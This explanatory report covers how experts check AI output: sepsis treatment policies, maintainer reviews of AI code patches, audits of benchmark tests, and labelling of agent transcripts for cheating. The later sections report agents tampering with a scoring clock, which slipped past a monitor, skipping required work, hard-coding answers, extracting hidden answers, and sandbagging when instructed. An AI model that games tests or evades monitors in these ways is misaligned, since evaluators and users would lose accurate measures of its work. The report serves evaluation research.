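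The researchers tested the policy on 79,073 further admissions from other hospitals. Off-policy evaluation estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. Patients whose doses matched its recommendations had the lowest death rate. Imperial College London announced the system to the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, but the researchers said it still needed clinical trials.

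Gottesman and colleagues had shown earlier that year that both kinds of evidence, the estimated value and the matching doses, are unreliable. Three members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote that paper.

### What the critics found

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the AI Clinician's published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They built their own version of the system and plotted its recommendations for one patient. The policy recommended no treatment during a 15-hour period when the patient's average arterial pressure was often below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg.

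They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure might collapse and then recover after a vasopressor. The summary of that step could show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor, so the policy might learn to give the drug to people who do not need it.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the system was a proof of concept and far from ready to guide treatment. They said their critics had used a different model, with one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. One "cherry-picked" trajectory from that model, they argued, could not show how the AI Clinician behaves. They added that the patient was unusual, since the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours.

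The AI Clinician's developers defended rewarding only survival, because treatments that improve blood pressure in the short term can make patients less likely to survive. They added that the AI Clinician did not recommend actions that doctors almost never take. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time.

The complaint about the single trajectory is fair, but the last figure still means that the recommended action was rare in 237 states. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, examined cases of this kind after rebuilding the policy from the AI Clinician team's public code. They searched for recommendations much more aggressive than normal practice and for predicted outcomes much better than the actual ones. They then compared the predicted course of treatment with the patient's medical notes.

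One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. For patients in the same state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor. Doctors had given the recommended treatment only six times, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92 per cent. If survival were equally likely under both treatments, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time (0.92⁶). The algorithm did not account for the small sample.

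Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure. The model simulated five courses of treatment under the learned policy, and the patient survived in all of them. This was hard to believe given the patient's notes, because fluids and vasopressors cannot treat a tumour.

The team then checked whether such problems were common. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8 per cent were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9 per cent of real ones. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs before discharge. The gap arose partly because the AI Clinician's data stopped after 20 steps and counted patients as having left at that point, so the model learned to predict early discharges. Komorowski and colleagues had reported that simulated and real stays averaged almost the same length, 14.51 and 14.42 steps, but Ji and colleagues compared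 the whole range of lengths and found that short stays were far too common in the simulation.

Reading the two patients' notes gave the reviewers specific suspicions that they could test on thousands of other cases. Two patients would prove little on their own, and Komorowski's team had rejected "proof-by-example".

### Hazards that doctors define in advance

Several members of the AI Clinician team later looked for dangerous recommendations more systematically. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazardous choices with help from clinical experts and counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them.

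| Hazardous decision | Steps at which a patient was at risk | How often doctors chose it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum dose of vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The maximum dose of fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

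The AI Clinician chose three of the hazards significantly less often than doctors did, but the difference for the third hazard in the table was not significant. The researchers then added a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy. Over the whole dataset, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original policy recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, so the penalty reduced hazardous recommendations by only about 6 per cent.

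The rule for low blood pressure, which implies that doctors wrongly neglected more than half of the cases, is probably too crude. Untreated patients tended to be less ill, so their doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure, and some were near the end of life. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need an abnormally high blood pressure, which might explain a few of the large vasopressor doses. A doctor who read the notes could often recognise these exceptions, so the rules seem better suited to choosing cases for review than to judging them. The retrained policy also needs testing against new hazards, because it was trained to avoid the original four.

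### Doctors at a simulated bedside

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors can spot a bad recommendation while treating a patient. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians each worked through six cases in a simulated ward, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the research team.

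The doctors examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI system's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could revise their doses or ask for a senior opinion or, if they were senior themselves, a second opinion. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses. This last question separates mere disagreement from concern about the patient's safety.

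The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first was always safe, so that doctors would develop some trust in the system. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on old records, and revealed only afterwards that they had invented its recommendations.

| | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
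|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The paper's abstract gives rejection rates of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent for safe ones, but the two figures are counted differently. The 92 per cent includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation, on the assumption that a senior doctor would probably have rejected it. The 29 per cent includes only doctors who stopped the recommendation. If requests for a senior opinion counted for safe recommendations too, that figure would be between 36 and 65 per cent, depending on how many doctors both stopped the recommendation and asked for an opinion. The fair comparison counts only doctors who stopped the recommendation, which was 83 per cent for unsafe recommendations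 and 29 per cent for safe ones.

About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead without a senior doctor's intervention. Stopping 29 per cent of safe recommendations could also be a serious problem in practice, where unsafe ones should be much rarer than in the experiment. If 100 recommendations in 10,000 were unsafe, doctors intervening at the same rates would stop 83 of these and 2,871 safe ones, so only about 3 per cent of their interventions would prevent an unsafe treatment.

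Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and more experienced doctors stopped 83 per cent, but the difference was not significant. (These figures are not quite consistent with the overall figure of 83 per cent.) The less experienced doctors were much more likely to ask for another opinion (70 per cent compared with 28 per cent). If these requests also count as catching an unsafe recommendation, the less experienced doctors caught 94 per cent and the more experienced doctors 91 per cent. A hospital could rely on the requests only if a senior doctor were available to answer them.

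In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, accepted a recommendation they had wanted to stop. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen with real colleagues, but it shows that a doctor can be talked out of a correct judgement.

### Did the explanations help?

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. The explanations covered the patient's predicted outcome, how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives,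 which measurements had influenced that choice and which past patients the system had learned from. Doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

Doctors also did not look back at the chart, monitor or mannequin more often after an unsafe recommendation. They may have rejected the recommendation because it was far from the dose they had just chosen. They rated the explanations useful, averaging 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. Since all four explanations appeared together, the study could not isolate the effect of each one.

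### What the 29 per cent means

The 29 per cent is a false rejection rate only if the "safe" doses were right. Festor and colleagues had specialists check that the cases and recommendations were credible, but sepsis has no agreed correct dose. The doctors' initial prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. Some may have stopped a "safe" recommendation for a good reason, and others because their own preferred dose was worse.

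The unsafe doses are less open to dispute because they were meant to look wrong to most clinicians. For the same reason, the 83 per cent figure probably overestimates how well doctors would catch subtler mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. The doctors were also under no time pressure and made one decision per patient, without seeing how the patient responded.

If a learned policy is supposed to improve on current practice, some of its recommendations should look strange to doctors, who have to tell the better treatments from the harmful ones. Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Their experiment did not test it, because it contained no recommendation that looked dangerous but was better than what the doctors would have done.

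### When doctors improve the advice

A doctor can also change a recommendation instead of accepting or stopping it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied this with advice from a real model. The model found the 100 most similar situations in past records and ranked 12 treatment combinations by how many of those patients had died. It recommended treatments from the same kind of data as a reinforcement learner, though it was not strictly one.

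In a test on 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments were very different. The researchers chose six complex cases and asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat some or all of them. Five specialists who had not seen the model's advice rated every possible treatment beforehand, and a decision counted as optimal if it received their highest rating for that case.

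| What the doctor saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommended treatment did far better than the recommendations alone. They also did significantly better than doctors who saw treatments to avoid, but no form of advice was significantly better than no advice.

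These doctors were not especially good at deciding when to accept the advice. They chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided doctors did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. They did better when they adjusted the advice. When the recommendation was poor, they more often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. One doctor said the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

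A study that recorded only whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this. A good result for the patient is also weak evidence that the policy was sound, because the doctor may have corrected its advice. The specialists' ratings don't prove which treatment is best either, since they reflect current expertise and nobody gave the patients these treatments to see what happened.

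Clinical trials could answer that question. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most of the evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment still comes from past records. To show why this matters, Festor and colleagues describe an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on old data, but patients did worse when hospitals used it.

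### Policies that are easier to review

Keeping a policy close to what doctors already do can make it easier to review. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the patient, to sort patients into groups whose doctors made similar choices. The policy then recommends only the k most common treatments in each group, with probabilities proportional to how often doctors chose them.

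Suppose that 50 of 100 similar patients received treatment A, 30 received B, 15 received C and 5 received D. With k = 2, the policy considers only the two most common treatments, and recommends A with a probability of 62.5 per cent (50/80) and B with 37.5 per cent. A variant recommends whichever of the two had the better average outcome. The policy could not recommend D even if all five patients who received it survived, so it avoids the mistake Ji and colleagues found in the heart-surgery case.

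A doctor can read the questions in the tree and object if they leave out something important. Off-policy estimates also become more reliable, because more of the recorded patients received treatments that the policy might have chosen. In tests on sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis, Matsson and colleagues estimated that their policies did better on average than current practice, while the estimates for policies from reinforcement learning varied too much to be very useful.

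Letting a policy recommend several treatments makes it easier to evaluate, but the doctor must then choose among them. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, conflicting options frustrated some doctors, and those who saw several options did no better than those who got no advice. A hospital might therefore evaluate a policy with several options but show doctors only one at first.

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows larger departures from practice. It ranks doctors' past decisions by quality, learns a reward from the ranking and trains a policy that mostly agrees with the successful decisions. For sepsis, the estimated death rate is 19.6 per cent lower than with the best competing method, but this estimate also comes from old records. Reviewers could concentrate on the cases where the policy departs from practice.

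A policy limited to common treatments cannot recommend one that doctors rarely use, even if it is better. It may also repeat a mistake that most doctors make, and a reviewer who makes the same mistake is unlikely to object.

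## What do software maintainers find in AI code that passed its tests?

Programmers can repeat automated tests as often as they like, and developers rely on this when they train language models to write software. The model changes a program and earns a reward if the tests pass. Tests therefore serve as a proxy reward in training and in many of the benchmarks that measure the trained models.

Maintainers, the experts responsible for open-source software projects, already judge AI code every day. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code, called a patch, by opening a pull request. A maintainer then merges the patch, asks for changes or closes the request. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 per cent of the pull requests his project receives. Researchers can compare maintainers' decisions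 with test results to find out what the tests miss.

### A first comparison

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, without seeing the original developers' tests. Its work passed those tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's own staff then examined 15 of the attempts, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

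| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the main function, most problems were about as common in the attempts that passed as in those that failed. Four attempts is a very small sample, but a test that checks only what a program does cannot detect poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average for a whole task, so the agent's work was useful but incomplete.

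### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five language models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real codebases. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. By METR's counts for each model, 265 patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had apparently failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were too strict.

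The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, the website where they normally review code, in private copies of each project as it was before the bug was fixed. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and did not tell them who had written which patch.

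Hiding who wrote the code matters because maintainers may treat AI code differently when they recognise it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing them, and the reasons they did give ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me". By contrast, the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted someone to explain the patch, check it properly and take responsibility for it after the merge. Neither result shows how much prejudice there is against AI code, since people may claim to be more generous in a survey than they are in practice.

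The blinding was imperfect. METR acknowledges that maintainers might have recognised human patches already in their project, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others. Maintainers also saw several patches for the same bug, which could have made them stricter or more lenient as they went on, but METR found no sign of this.

### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent (about 32) of the 47 human patches, even though their projects had merged all of them. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated around 85 per cent of the human patches as at least 80 per cent ready to merge. This suggests that not every rejection of an AI patch can be blamed on the AI.

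METR corrects for the maintainers' strictness by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by the rate for human ones:

corrected rate = raw rate / human baseline.

If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50 per cent.

The correction makes sense if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Let s be the share of AI patches that are good enough to merge, and h the share of good patches that maintainers accept. The raw rate is then s × h, and dividing by h gives s. But if maintainers also accept a share f of the bad patches, the raw rate becomes

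s × h + (1 − s) × f,

and therefore

s = (raw rate − f) / (h − f).

If maintainers accept 10 per cent of faulty patches (f = 0.10), a raw rate of 34 per cent means that only about 41 per cent of the AI's patches are good enough (0.24/0.58). The simple correction gives 50 per cent, which is too high if maintainers sometimes miss faults.

The baseline is also uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the corrected rate in the example anywhere from 62 down to 42 per cent. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

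After the correction, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points below those from the automated grader, compared with 34.9 points before it. The correction leaves the grader's scores unchanged because every human patch passes the tests. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 per cent of the problems, while maintainers accepted its patches on about 23 per cent before the correction and 33 per cent after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

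The corrected gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either higher standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. It was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. There is only weak evidence that the gap between the maintainers' scores and the grader's is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

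### Poor code, failed fixes and gaming

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor. Poor code includes patches that are too long or ignore the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a working patch with poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly by writing better code. GPT-5's code quality was considerably lower than that of the Anthropic models.

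One task in a later benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), required an agent to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the right text, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code.

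These problems are not necessarily reward hacking. Training against tests may help explain poor code, because tests do not measure readability, but neglecting something that earns no reward is different from exploiting a flaw in the score. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug meets the benchmark's goal, even if it does not meet the project's standards.

A patch that fails to solve the problem could be gamed, like the postage program that stored ten answers, or it could be an honest mistake. METR's form had no category for gaming, so maintainers would probably have recorded both as failures of core functionality. Maintainers also saw only the finished patches, not the trajectories that produced them. The study therefore cannot show how many patches were gamed, and it gives no reason to think that most of the rejected ones were.

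METR checked for gaming in the 2025 comparison and excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. A maintainer might have merged those patches, since nothing is wrong with the code itself. Finding this kind of cheating usually requires reading the agent's transcript.

### How far the result applies

METR stresses that the study does not show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas the human patches had already been through the usual process of maintainer comments and revision. Many of the AI patches might have become acceptable after a request to follow the project's conventions, and better instructions might have prevented some of the problems.

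The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every pull request. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they could not run tests or style checks themselves. This may have made them more cautious about all patches, in which case the human baseline corrects for part of the effect. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. In the 2025 comparison, all four patches that passed had too few tests.

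The study's models are also old by now. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They turned their judgement into a list of criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch earns points for each criterion it meets.

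Each maintainer had to try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and to write a valid but unusual solution to see whether the grader would reject it. The benchmark also treats some cheating separately from poor work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs that consulted a source containing the solution score zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first in Cognition's October results, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with 45.5 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 42.8 per cent. The new version gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. The scores are shares of the available points, not of patches that maintainers would merge, so they cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed. Tests and an AI model apply the criteria, and maintainers do not read each patch. Cognition has a commercial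 interest in the subject and includes one of its own models in the ranking.

De Icaza writes that AI fixes for his project have gone from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right over the past year. This is one maintainer's impression, but it suggests that METR's results don't describe current agents.

### Faults that maintainers miss

Maintainers also merge patches that turn out to be faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people in the same projects. The odds that a merged patch later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10 per cent of human patches needed a fix, the figure for agents would be about 15 per cent. The difference could partly reflect the kinds of task people give to agents.

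Claims about speed seem particularly easy to accept without checking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of 28 patches that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, unfixed code. Such a test does not show that the patch works, but seeing it pass may reassure a maintainer. FrontierCode checks for this problem by running the agent's tests on the old code, where they should fail.

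These studies are a reason to doubt METR's simple correction, which assumes that maintainers accept no bad patches. They do not provide the value of f needed for a better correction, because they cover only merged patches and so cannot show what share of all bad patches maintainers accepted.

### Experts who review the tests

Experts can review the grader as well as the agent's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

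| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions |
| The tests check for something the description omits | 18.8% | The description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

Such tests can falsely reject a correct patch. The maintainers in METR's study mostly looked for the opposite error, bad patches that the tests had accepted. The two errors do not cancel out, because an agent may lose credit for good work on one problem and gain it for bad work on another.

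The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 82 faulty ones would be 16 per cent of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed.

An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent by the time of the audit, partly by solving problems that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or task details from memory. A maintainer who read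 only a patch produced this way would have had no reason to object, but solving a problem from memory is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

OpenAI's findings also bear on METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked the 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and METR's patches were not a random sample either. If the tests reject more good patches than METR estimated, maintainers would accept some of those patches, and the true gap would be smaller than METR calculated.

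Experts had already screened the benchmark when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, of which at least 82 had serious faults. An overly strict test probably looks reasonable until someone writes a correct solution that fails it. The later reviewers also had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing.

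In response to the first audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

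The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review. Of the faults, this one matters most for reward hacking because it lets an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any faults in those were not counted.

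## How is cheating identified in agents' transcripts, and do reviewers agree?

Cheating that leaves no trace in a finished patch is often visible in the agent's transcript, but someone has to find the right transcript among thousands and decide whether it shows cheating. Evaluators use these judgments to correct scores and test monitors, so it matters whether two careful reviewers would reach the same judgment.

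### How METR labelled its transcripts

METR had begun using monitors to look for cheating in its evaluations, but it had no transcripts already labeled for cheating to test them on. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 language models attempt 403 software and research tasks.

METR's staff looked for reward hacking by investigating anomalous scores, searching the transcripts for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "fast path", and having language models classify some of the transcripts. A person then reviewed every suspected case before it entered the dataset.

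It helps to search in several ways because each can miss an obvious case. In one transcript, an agent that was asked to speed up some code replaced the scoring program's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, and described the trick in a comment. A monitor based on the language model o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and described the agent's changes as "valid algorithmic optimizations". However, a thousandfold speed-up would stand out in a list of scores.

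METR also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, but found no severe natural cases. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the cases too easy to spot, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. Contractors also reviewed ordinary transcripts to confirm that they were benign, because researchers need benign examples in the dataset to measure false alarms.

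| Transcripts in MALT | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewed: the model misbehaved, or did something else of interest, without being told to | 171 |
| Reviewed: the model followed an instruction to misbehave | 1,505 |
| Reviewed: benign | 1,014 |
| Not reviewed one by one, presumed benign | 8,229 |

People thus reviewed 2,690 transcripts in all. The 171 natural cases carry 184 labels, because one transcript can have several.

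| Label | Natural cases | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | The agent bypasses or ignores the task's constraints. Asked to speed up a training script, one agent skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. |
| Giving up | 32 | The agent stops although it has plenty of resources left. |
| Reasoning about the task | 15 | The agent considers what kind of task it has, for example whether it is a test. |
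| Other | 34 | The agent hard-codes answers, tries possibilities by brute force or shows that it knows it is in an evaluation. |

The labels describe what an agent attempted, even if the attempt failed. METR chose this partly because success is often hard to define and because models may try to sandbag before they can do it well. But METR acknowledges that an attempt can be ambiguous. The labels also don't establish motives, since an agent that gives up early may be sandbagging or may have run out of ideas.

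The number of cases also depends on how the labeller defines each category. MALT labels hard-coded answers as "other", because some users will care less about them than about tampering with the score. Under this scheme, the postage program that stored ten answers would not be among the 103 cases of reward hacking.

### Why the counts are not a base rate

METR warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful measure of the base rate, so dividing 103 by 2,690 does not show that models cheat in 4 per cent of attempts. More than half of the reviewed transcripts come from a model that METR had told to misbehave, and METR chose many of the others because they looked suspicious.

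Dividing by all 10,919 transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because METR estimates that 6 per cent of the presumed benign transcripts are mislabelled. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural cases that reviewers confirmed.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a keyword search picks out 100 transcripts, including 30 of the 50. Reviewers who judge all 100 correctly will find cheating in 30 per cent of them, although the base rate across all 1,000 is 5 per cent. A random sample would give a fairer but rough estimate of the base rate. If 10 of 200 randomly chosen transcripts contained cheating, the base rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent.

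Even a good estimate of how often agents cheat applies only to particular models and tasks. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 0.9 per cent of 4,000 attempts at programming problems when the instructions did not encourage taking them. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with a tempting shortcut planted in each, and their AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking.

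### How the verdict changes a score

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on these labels. As it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's working time) at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate the expert's time for every task and then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. One can write such a curve as

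p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of length t, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. At t = h the probability is one half. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert 2.5 hours and at 20 per cent of those that take 40 hours.

The suite contains 228 tasks, after METR (2026) added 73 and removed 15 in January. In the same revision, METR changed its estimates of how long 26 tasks take an expert, so the curve's horizontal axis also depends on human judgement.

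METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, each treating cheating attempts differently.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
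| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

All three treatments use the same transcripts. Counting the attempts as failures underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Dropping them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

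METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

Individual verdicts also affect the curve, and a few false acceptances or false rejections on the longest tasks could move the estimate considerably.

Newer models are hard to place on the same scale. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a test of how efficiently the model could speed up the training of a small language model, and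 on information from Anthropic. None of these assessments gives a figure comparable to Sol's 11.3 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Correcting agreement for chance

An evaluator who relies on a reviewer's verdicts will want to know whether a second reviewer would confirm them. The percentage of transcripts on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because reviewers who pass most transcripts will often agree. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 transcripts and each flags 10 as cheating, but only 5 transcripts are flagged by both. They agree on 90% of the transcripts, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

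| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer passes | 5 | 85 |

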